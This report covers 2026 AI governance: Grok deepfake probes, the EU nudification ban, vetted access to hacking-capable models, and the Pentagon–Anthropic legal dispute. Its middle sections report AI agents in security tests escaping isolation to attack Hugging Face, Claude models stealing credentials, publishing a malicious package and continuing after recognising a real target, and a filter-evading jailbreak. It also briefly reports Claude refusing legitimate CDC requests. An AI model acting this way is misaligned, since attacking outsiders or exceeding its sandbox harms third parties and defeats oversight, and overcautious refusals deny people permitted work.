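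Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, moved quickly at first. It contacted X on 5 January, demanded an explanation by 9 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases it can ask a court to have a site blocked. Figueiredo reports that the case centres on whether X properly assessed the risks of Grok's image editing (2026, *Grok ban remains on table, but UK regulator warns of ‘high bar’*).

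The investigation then slowed down. On 3 February, Ofcom decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in the case, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline (2026). British law treats an AI image shared on a social network like any other post, but the law firm Katten explains that the law doesn't cover some chatbots that interact only with their own user. In February and March, Ofcom's researchers planned to test X and Grok from accounts they controlled. In October, Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content, after X had fixed an unrelated problem with age checks for pornography. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that it had not issued even a provisional finding nine months after opening the case.

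Grok posted most of these images in nine days. Regulators can't be expected to reach a verdict that quickly, because they have to gather evidence and give a company the chance to reply. The European Commission ordered X in January to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026, and the Commission's own investigation was still open when Vergnolle wrote on 3 December.

Early pressure may have achieved more than the investigations have so far. X announced its broader limits within ten days of Ofcom's first contact, while the British government was preparing to outlaw creating sexual images of people without their consent. X's promise to block images "where it’s illegal" suggests that the law influenced the decision, although bad publicity could also explain it.

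### The EU ban on AI-generated intimate images

The Grok scandal also led to new law. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the EU's AI Act contained no ban on AI-generated intimate images. The member states and the European Parliament both added one in March 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The Next Web's *Brussels strikes deal to thin out AI Act and outlaw nudification apps* reports that lawmakers had wanted the ban since the controversy over Grok.

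Since 2 December 2026, nobody may sell, launch or use an AI system in the EU to make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material. Radel-Cormann (2026) explains in *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* that developers are liable if they build a system for this purpose, or if their general system lacks adequate safeguards and such images are a foreseeable result that people can reproduce without significant technical changes. Users break the law only if they make such material on purpose.

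A general image editor that undresses strangers on request fits the second case well. Because X is a very large platform, the EU's AI Office would enforce the ban against an AI system built into it, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The ban came eleven months too late to cover the January images, many of which might not have broken it anyway. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, which reproduces the legislators' reasons, excludes from the ban realistic, partly nude images that show neither intimate parts nor sexually explicit activity. So Grok could probably still put a stranger in an ordinary bikini, which was one of the most common requests, without breaking this law.

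The reference to significant technical changes also matters for open-weight models. If someone has to retrain a downloaded model before it will make such images, the developer may not be responsible, but the person who uses the retrained model to make them is.

Enforcement has only just begun. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that on the first day of the ban, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about nudification apps on their services. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) found nine of the ten most popular nudification websites still accessible in the EU. One day is too short to judge a law, but Vergnolle's broader criticism is reasonable, because the EU already had rules that required X to assess and reduce such risks, and new rules won't help much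 if existing ones aren't enforced.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Developers test whether their models can hack by giving them targets on a simulated network, often without the safeguards that restrict ordinary customers. During these tests, the company is deliberately running a capable attacker, so it has to know which computers the model can reach.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026, during a test OpenAI was running. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found out only four days later, on 20 July, that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its August technical report on the incident. It announced this the next day.

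OpenAI can hardly be blamed for not repairing the software flaw that let the agents escape, since nobody had known about it, but its supervision is harder to excuse. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI should have noticed activity on that scale within hours, but it didn't identify the source of the attack until a week after the attack ended.

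### Anthropic's three breaches

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The review began on 23 July, and Anthropic published the results a week later in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In six runs, or about one in 23,500, Claude had broken into the systems of a real organisation.

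All six incidents took place in or around exercises run by Irregular, an outside company that tests AI models' hacking skills. Claude had to find secret data hidden on a fictional company's network. Anthropic told Claude in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the machines connected. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) reports that neither company noticed until the July review, and that the instructions did not limit where Claude could look.

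- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. Over four runs it took login details and got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. Anthropic considers this the most serious of the three incidents.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in PyPI, a public library of code. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used login details stolen from it to get further into that company's systems.
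- An internal research model reached the live systems of a third organisation. Financial Express' *How Anthropic’s Claude AI ‘gained unauthorised access’ to 3 organisations* reports that it stopped when it recognised that they were real.

Anthropic hasn't named the three companies. Two of them did not know anything had happened until Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it announced the hacks, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026).

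| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches | 11–13 July | April onwards |
| Developer identified them | 20 July | 23–24 July |
| Developer told the public | 21 July | 30 July |
| From breach to identification | 7 to 9 days | 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest |
| From identification to disclosure | 1 day | About 6 days |

Both companies published their findings quickly, and most of the delay came earlier, when neither knew what its models had done. Anthropic also waited three days after identifying the breaches before telling the victims on 27 July. That isn't long for a corporate investigation, but until then a company whose passwords Claude had taken had no reason to change them.

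### Misaligned agents and careless people

The agents' conduct was partly a misalignment problem, since neither company wanted its models to attack outsiders. METR concluded that OpenAI's agents mainly seemed to be trying to understand how the test's scoring system worked.

Anthropic says it found no evidence of a model "pursuing a goal of its own". In its view, the models did what the test asked, mostly in the false belief that everything they could reach was part of the exercise. This is a fair description of some of the runs. In two of the four Opus 4.7 runs, Claude wrongly concluded that the real company belonged in the test. But in at least one run, Opus 4.7 carried on after working out that its target was probably real. Mythos 5 worked hard to publish its package, and tried several ways of paying for a phone number it needed to open an account. *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies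 during supposedly sealed tests* (Horne, 2026) reports that Anthropic conceded that Claude's actions "fall short of ideal behavior".

People were responsible for the conditions that made the harm possible, although a better-behaved model would have stopped, as the research model did. Staff at Anthropic and Irregular left the test machines connected and failed to notice for months. Staff at OpenAI missed a large attack by their own agents, and the public first heard about it from the victim. These failures of configuration, supervision and reporting would have been dangerous even with a model that only sometimes misjudged its surroundings. Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck told SC Media (*Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing*, 2026) that "a model’s own judgement is not a containment control". He recommends test networks that block outside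 connections by default and log every attempt to make one.

### Whether necessity and openness excuse the tests

The companies' best defence is that somebody has to test hacking agents. A developer that didn't would release its models without knowing how much they could help a criminal, and would have no basis for restricting the dangerous ones. This justifies the tests but not the internet connection, which the exercises didn't need. Anthropic had stated in its own instructions that there was no connection. Trying to open an outside web page from one of the test machines would probably have revealed the mistake before the first run.

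The other defence is that the companies came forward voluntarily. This defence is stronger for Anthropic than for OpenAI, because Hugging Face had already made the attack on it public. Two of Anthropic's victims had noticed nothing, so the company could probably have kept quiet. It published unflattering details, urged other developers to check their own records, and said it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", as quoted in Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. Treating a company harshly after it does this could discourage others from looking for similar incidents.

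But a company can disclose only what it finds. The evidence had been in Anthropic's records since April, and the company didn't look for it until a competitor's accident gave it a reason to. Without the attack on Hugging Face, the first victim might still not know it had been affected. Outsiders also have to trust Anthropic's count, because the company reviewed its own tests.

The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautions that two disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern". They also don't show that other developers were more careful, since the breaches at Anthropic were found only through a deliberate search. Anthropic stopped its hacking tests on the day it found the first signs of trouble. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, records that the company later paused training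 and tightened its security. Nobody has yet reported whether the new precautions work.

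## Limits on who may use Claude Mythos and GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic was giving Claude Mythos 5, the model behind the malicious PyPI package, only to vetted organisations when it discovered the model's breaches in July 2026. By then OpenAI also offered its least restricted hacking tools only to vetted users, and the US government had begun to influence who got such models.

### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first model in the Mythos line, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. About 50 organisations got access through a programme called Project Glasswing. The 11 launch partners included Amazon's cloud division, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and CrowdStrike. Most of the other organisations build or maintain important software. Anthropic offered the participants up to $100 million in free use.

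Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) argues that the people responsible for the most widely used software should be the first to search it for flaws with Mythos Preview. Attackers could use the same skill to find those flaws, and other developers would soon have models with it. Some of those developers might be careless about who used their models. Mythos Preview had already found a flaw that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It had found another in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem.

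This plan works well for shared software. If the maintainers of Linux fix a flaw, every hospital that installs the update benefits, even if nobody at the hospital has ever used Mythos. The plan helps less with software that a hospital wrote for itself.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model independently. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it was the first model to complete the 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, which AISI later used to test open models. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It also succeeded 73% of the time at expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

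The simulation was easier than most real attacks because the network had no defenders, Mythos Preview started with access to it, and setting off alarms had no consequences. The result is good evidence that the model could take over a small, badly protected network by itself, but AISI could not say how it would do against a well-defended one. Many real victims are badly protected, so Anthropic had good reason not to sell the model to everyone.

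In May, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the simulated corporate attack in 6 of 10 attempts and was the first model to complete the institute's other simulation, which involves industrial equipment. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the corporate attack in 3 of 10 attempts, as many as Mythos Preview had managed a month earlier. OpenAI offered GPT-5.5 to the public with safeguards and gave vetted security researchers a version with fewer, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Anthropic's limits on who used Mythos could keep the ability rare only until competitors' models had it too.

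### Reports of unauthorised access

Glasswing's limits may have failed on the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. On 21 April, Bloomberg News reported that a handful of people had been using the model since then. They belonged to a private online group that collects information about unreleased AI models. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, explains that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group then guessed where the model was hosted, partly from details of Anthropic's past practices that had leaked from Mercor, an AI training company.

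Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems. The other news accounts all rely on Bloomberg's, so they don't add independent evidence. Still, The Next Web reports that the group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, which makes the story credible.

Bloomberg reported that the group did not use the model for cyberattacks. This was lucky, because a spy agency with the same contractor's help would have been very unlikely to reveal its access to a journalist, as the group did. Vetting 50 organisations does little to restrict access if a supplier's employee can let in somebody else.

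### A voluntary review by the government

On 2 June, Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare companies. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that checking, reporting and repairing them had become the bottleneck. The number of flaws found therefore doesn't show how much safer the software had become. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and thought hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would probably need such tools.

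The same day, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It told officials to design a review process for new models with strong hacking abilities:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, after consulting other officials. A classified set of tests determines the threshold.
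2. The developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government work together to choose the partners that get early access.

Developers can decline to take part, and the order rules out using this process to create a compulsory licence for new models. A rejected draft from May would have allowed the government 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the process could miss dangerous models if major developers refuse to join, the definition is too narrow or the review is too short.

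Officials finished the framework in August but did not publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies would get the details, so even American allies would have to guess how it worked. People briefed on the framework told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that it covers only closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities and does not clearly define that phrase.

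Officials have a good reason to keep the tests themselves secret, since a developer could otherwise train a model to do well, or badly, on them. It is much harder to justify hiding the rules that decide which companies must be tested and who gets early access. The companies that know those rules include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to the AI Now Institute, a research group. A smaller competitor or a foreign bank cannot tell whether officials are applying the rules fairly.

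### The shutdown of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released one new model in two versions. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners, and released Fable 5 to the public with filters that pass risky questions about hacking and biology to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

Only a week earlier, Anthropic had written that, as far as it knew, no developer had built safeguards good enough for a general release of Mythos-level abilities. The company says it doubled the staff working on the problem in the month before the launch, and that testers, including the US government and AISI, found no universal jailbreak. FAR.AI's tests that summer found none either, so the safeguards seem to have been strong.

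Three days after the launch, on a Friday evening, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on both versions. The controls barred all foreign nationals from using them, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both versions for every customer, including Americans.

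The department's letter gave no details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic gave a fuller account on 30 June in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite its filters. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

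Anthropic repeated the work with other models. Many weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If these results are right, the technique gave attackers almost no extra help, and withdrawing the product from users worldwide was disproportionate. This is Anthropic's own judgement, and the company wanted its product back, but it did name the models it tried. It also says that CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

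The dispute was harder to resolve because companies and officials had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. They would score each jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How little work does it take to turn it into an attack?
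- How easily can other people find or obtain it?

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two. It might score higher on the others, because it essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. A shared scale would help people describe such a case, but they could still disagree about whether an easy trick that helps attackers only slightly justifies a recall.

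### How access returned, and what remains unexplained

On 26 June, the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both versions on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the conditions in general terms, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic would look for and deal with security risks, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government. Anthropic lists more specific commitments, some of which continue earlier work:

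- giving officials early access to major new models and their safeguards
- telling them quickly about serious jailbreaks and misuse, and sending them its threat reports before publication
- providing staff and computing power for joint research
- working on a voluntary security standard for the whole industry

Anthropic also trained a new filter, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. But the filter interrupts legitimate users' ordinary programming work more often, even though Anthropic considers what it blocks to be routine defensive work.

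Several parts of the order remain hard to understand. The letter did not explain why a weakness in Fable 5's filters was a reason to withdraw Mythos 5, which already had fewer filters and went only to trusted partners. It is also unclear why nationality mattered, since an American criminal could have used the same trick. Officials may have wanted to act at once and used export law because it was the quickest tool available. Executive Order 14409, signed ten days earlier, had given them no power to recall a model.

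The government was already in conflict with Anthropic because the Pentagon had moved to exclude the company's products in February, as Harris and Cho recount in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. A political motive is therefore possible, but the timing alone doesn't establish one. It is also unclear what sort of jailbreak would lead to another order. Fortune called the outcome a "fragile truce" in its headline on a report by Bove (2026), *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

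### OpenAI's restrictions

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Although the process was formally voluntary, OpenAI had a strong reason to agree, because an official order had just kept a competitor's best model off the market for more than two weeks.

In *Path to Astra*, a post from September 2026, OpenAI said its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, was its first model to reach "Critical", a level of hacking ability in the company's own risk framework. The public version, which OpenAI began releasing on 3 September, refuses advanced hacking requests. Axios reported that month that OpenAI would limit the full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI said it planned to widen access and offer less restrictive safeguards through a programme called Daybreak.

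Anthropic still divided access in a similar way in November. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that Mythos 5.2, for vetted users, and Fable 5.2, for everyone, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Under Glasswing, the public had no access to the model. Now anyone can use a version of it, with filters that block its most dangerous abilities. A good enough jailbreak of the public version would therefore give an attacker much of the capability that vetting is meant to restrict.

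### How vetted access works

Anthropic loosened its restrictions on defenders over the year. In August, it began letting customers on its Enterprise plans scan their own code with Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. On 6 October, it expanded its Cyber Verification Program to three levels of access and announced that Glasswing's members would move to the highest. The table gives the rules as of early December, from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

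| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Simulated attacks that the target has authorised | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Who reviews | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, with the US government |
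| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | 2 days | 2 weeks | None |

An independent researcher applies with a passport or similar document, and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation applies through one of its administrators, who supplies its legal name, address and registration number. All applicants describe the security work they want to do.

A company that wants Red Team Access must also provide evidence of its experience. For a security-testing firm, this can be a recent public credit for finding a software flaw, or a recognised accreditation. A smaller firm without either must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers and show a recent piece of work. Organisations must also declare that they follow certain security practices, such as replacing access keys every seven days and, for the two higher levels, running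 background checks on staff.

Approval doesn't remove all limits. Anthropic forbids extortion, election interference and physical damage at every level of access, and its filters still block some requests. A security firm needs separate permission to use the model for client work.

Anthropic normally keeps users' data so that it can look for misuse. For Mythos models, the standard period is 30 days. Some organisations are already exempt from data retention and can remain exempt for internal work. Anthropic may have good reasons to trust them, but it will have less evidence if one of their employees misuses the model.

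A rejected applicant can try again after seven days, ideally with better evidence. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. The published rules don't mention an appeal to anyone outside the company. The lack of one matters little to a researcher who can find another tool, but a security firm that has built its business around Mythos could lose a lot from a mistaken decision.

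Because every level included Mythos, an individual with a paid subscription could now apply to use it with relaxed safeguards. Eight months earlier, Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations. The price had also fallen, from $25 to $8 per million input tokens.

### Who chooses the defenders

Critics of restricted release worry about favouritism. Axios called Anthropic and OpenAI the "kingmakers" of cybersecurity and reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. Early access lets security companies find flaws and improve their products before their competitors can. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were among Glasswing's launch partners. Axios also noted that restricted release lets the AI companies make money from a dangerous ability while appearing responsible.

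This objection was strongest in spring, when Anthropic selected partners without a public application process. Starting with the makers of widely used software was still sensible for a list of 50. The October rules are fairer because applicants can see what they need to provide. They still favour firms with certificates and a public record, but it is hard to vet anyone without looking at their record. The highest level remains the least transparent, with no target date and a review that involves the government.

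Another objection is that the government shouldn't be picking a company's customers. Officials could use that power to reward friends or punish critics, and in June they used it without giving Anthropic a detailed reason or publishing any criteria. This is a less convincing reason to leave the choice entirely to companies, which have commercial interests and can also refuse people without offering an independent appeal. The government may also know things about an applicant that a company doesn't, such as links to a foreign intelligence service.

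Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a process set by law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Such a process would benefit Anthropic by making its treatment more predictable, but it would also protect its competitors and customers. As far as outsiders can tell, the June order met none of these standards.

### Defenders outside the United States

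Foreign organisations had some access from early on. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, were among those that joined Glasswing in June. Ten days later, the export controls cut off foreigners' access to the newest model. Mythos 5 partially returned on 26 June, but only for American organisations. On 30 June, Anthropic was still talking to the government about access for its international partners.

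The harm from such a short interruption was probably small, partly because foreign users benefit when American companies repair shared software. The loss of trust could matter more, because a European power company that relies on an American model for its defence now knows that Washington can cut off its access overnight. It could keep an open Chinese model as a backup. The restrictions also do not stop groups such as Vapor Panda, which relied mostly on a DeepSeek model.

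The US government would also be involved if the power company wanted Specialized Access to test its own grid. Most operators won't need Specialized Access, since Anthropic considers Defense Access suitable for most of their work. But allied governments may reasonably object to a foreign state helping decide how they test their critical systems.

### Whether the limits make anyone safer

A restriction can create false confidence if people treat it as a lasting barrier. Outsiders apparently gained access to Mythos Preview on its first day, and OpenAI and the makers of open models were close behind Anthropic. Anthropic presented Glasswing as a way to give defenders a head start, and never claimed that it could keep such abilities rare for long.

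The evidence on that narrower aim is encouraging but incomplete. Mozilla repaired far more bugs in Firefox than usual after it got access, and Glasswing's partners found thousands of serious flaws elsewhere. The first attacker with a similar model could otherwise have exploited some of those flaws. But nobody has measured how many attacks the restrictions prevented, and a flaw that a partner has found but not repaired is still dangerous.

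Vetting is also better at keeping out malicious actors than careless ones. Anthropic and Irregular are experienced organisations with legitimate reasons to run hacking agents, and would presumably have passed any of these checks, but they still left Mythos 5 connected to the internet by mistake. Red Team Access requires applicants to declare that they control outbound connections from their networks, which helps prevent this kind of mistake only if the declaration is true.

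## The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic also sets limits on what governments may do with its models. In February 2026, it refused to let the US military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. The Pentagon insisted that it be allowed "all lawful uses". It then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk and phased Claude out. Two courts disagreed about whether the Pentagon had acted legally.

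### How the disagreement began

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), in which Judge Rita Lin ruled mostly for Anthropic, describes the dispute in detail. US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. By January 2026, the usage policy for Claude Gov allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

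The Pentagon did not seem to object to these two bans at first. While the bans were in force, it gave Anthropic a top-secret security clearance after 18 months of vetting, and an agreement worth up to $200 million. The military reportedly used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, which cites Al Jazeera.

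In autumn 2025, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform, and officials told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions. The company agreed to drop most of them but kept the two bans. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to include "any lawful use" in every contract for AI services.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic refused to support autonomous weapons because it thought current models were too unreliable. As Harris and Cho report, it argued that using them this way would endanger American troops and civilians. This objection is technical, so it might not apply to a more reliable model.

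The objection to surveillance concerned gaps in the law, so better engineering would not remove it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's head, told the Pentagon that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". An agency that lawfully holds several collections of data about ordinary people might be able to use AI to combine them and profile everyone, without a large staff and without breaking the law. A contract for "all lawful uses" would allow such profiling.

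Amodei accepted that the government makes military decisions and said Anthropic had never objected to any particular operation. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it found the bans unacceptable.

### The Pentagon's reasons

The Pentagon worried that a supplier could refuse a request during an operation. If software supporting an air defence system declines a task because the task resembles a forbidden use, commanders may have only seconds to find an alternative, and people may die. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told officials in December 2025 to call the company in real time if they needed an exception. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but a commander under attack can't wait for the company to respond.

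Officials also cited two incidents. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. Later, in a conversation with a Pentagon software supplier, an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Neither incident shows that Anthropic would sabotage anything. The company helped the CDC fix the problem, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that he had no objection to the operation. But the CDC case shows that a model can unexpectedly refuse a government user with a legitimate purpose.

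Another argument is about democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither chooses Anthropic's leaders. MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic's Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting* quotes Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, as saying that military authority belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vital supplier keeping control over lawful military uses. If every supplier set its own rules, the military's options would depend partly on whose software it had bought.

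This argument is convincing against a company that wants to approve individual operations, but less so against a ban that the customer knows about before signing, because the Pentagon can still buy from someone else. It also depends on elected officials and existing laws to prevent abuse, and Anthropic doubted that they would in the case of surveillance. Even at its strongest, the argument is a reason to replace Anthropic but not to punish it.

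### From an ultimatum to a ban

On 24 February, Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If Amodei did not, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without its restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation. He also barred every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have stopped an aircraft manufacturer from using Claude in its payroll office.

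On 3 March, Hegseth signed formal designations under two US procurement laws, § 3252 and § 4713. The designations were narrower than his announcement and allowed the Pentagon to exclude Anthropic from its own supply chain.

Negotiations continued anyway, and on the morning of 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close". According to the email, a court exhibit that Roger Parloff drew attention to, the remaining disagreement was about a few words in a clause on bulk data collection. Michael wanted "in accordance with" instead of "only as permitted under". "Only as permitted under" could require a law that specifically allows the collection, while "in accordance with" might require only that no law forbids it. The change mattered because Anthropic's main concern was that the law had gaps.

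### Two lawsuits with different results

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March. On 26 March, Judge Lin in California temporarily blocked the § 3252 designation, Trump's order and Hegseth's wider ban. She rejected the "Orwellian notion" that the government could brand an American company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with it, as AP (2026) reports. The government appealed.

The second case went to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, which on 8 April refused to suspend the § 4713 designation. The judges weighed financial harm to one company against the danger of courts managing military technology during the war with Iran. Defence contractors could therefore use Claude in their work for other customers but not for the Pentagon.

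The final rulings also went in opposite directions.

| | District court in California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August | 25 September |
| What it reviewed | § 3252 designation, Trump's order and Hegseth's wider ban | § 4713 designation |
| Who can pose a risk under the statute | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Is a bad motive necessary? | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
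| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No | Yes |
| Winner | Anthropic, on most claims | Pentagon, 2–1 |

### Why the courts could disagree

Section 3252 covers the risk that an adversary may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. Lin read this as a law against hidden attacks, such as a hostile supplier planting malicious code. A company that openly argues about its contract does not fit that description.

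Section 4713 applies to "any person" and includes the words "otherwise manipulate". Anthropic argued that manipulation must also involve bad intent, because the term appears in a list with sabotage and malicious acts. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, disagreed. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that he counted training Claude not to perform certain tasks as manipulation, regardless of Anthropic's reasons. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) adds that the majority did not dispute Lin's view that § 3252 requires a bad motive or that Anthropic had none. Both rulings could therefore be correct on this point.

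The majority's reading is troubling because every AI developer trains its models to do some things and not others. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson warned in dissent that a contractor would have to agree to the defense secretary's demands or risk being labelled a national security threat, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a logistics firm would be a supply chain risk if it refused to send staff into a war zone without protection. The defense secretary must also find that excluding a supplier is necessary for national security and that no milder measure is reasonably available. But these conditions protect contractors only if courts examine his findings closely, and the majority largely deferred to him.

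The courts also considered different dangers. Michael had warned in a four-page memo that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. Lin found no evidence for this. Anthropic could not reach a model after delivering it, and the Pentagon tested each new version before using it. The government eventually abandoned the claim. Katsas relied on the possibility that Anthropic could build its restrictions into a model during training, so that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage", which could happen without anyone at Anthropic intervening during the operation.

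Katsas's concern is reasonable, but it applies to other models as well as Claude. His colleague Neomi Rao called AI a "fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, and that is equally true of the models that replaced Claude. Anthropic stood out because it insisted on two restrictions. Testing could reveal many, but probably not all, unwanted refusals before a model reached the battlefield.

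The difference between sabotage and refusal also affects how to interpret Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act. Lin thought the threat contradicted the claim that Anthropic was dangerous, since nobody would force a suspected saboteur to supply military software. This is a good argument against a fear of sabotage, but an official who feared only that Anthropic would refuse could want to compel the company or replace it without contradiction.

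### Disagreements the statutes can't explain

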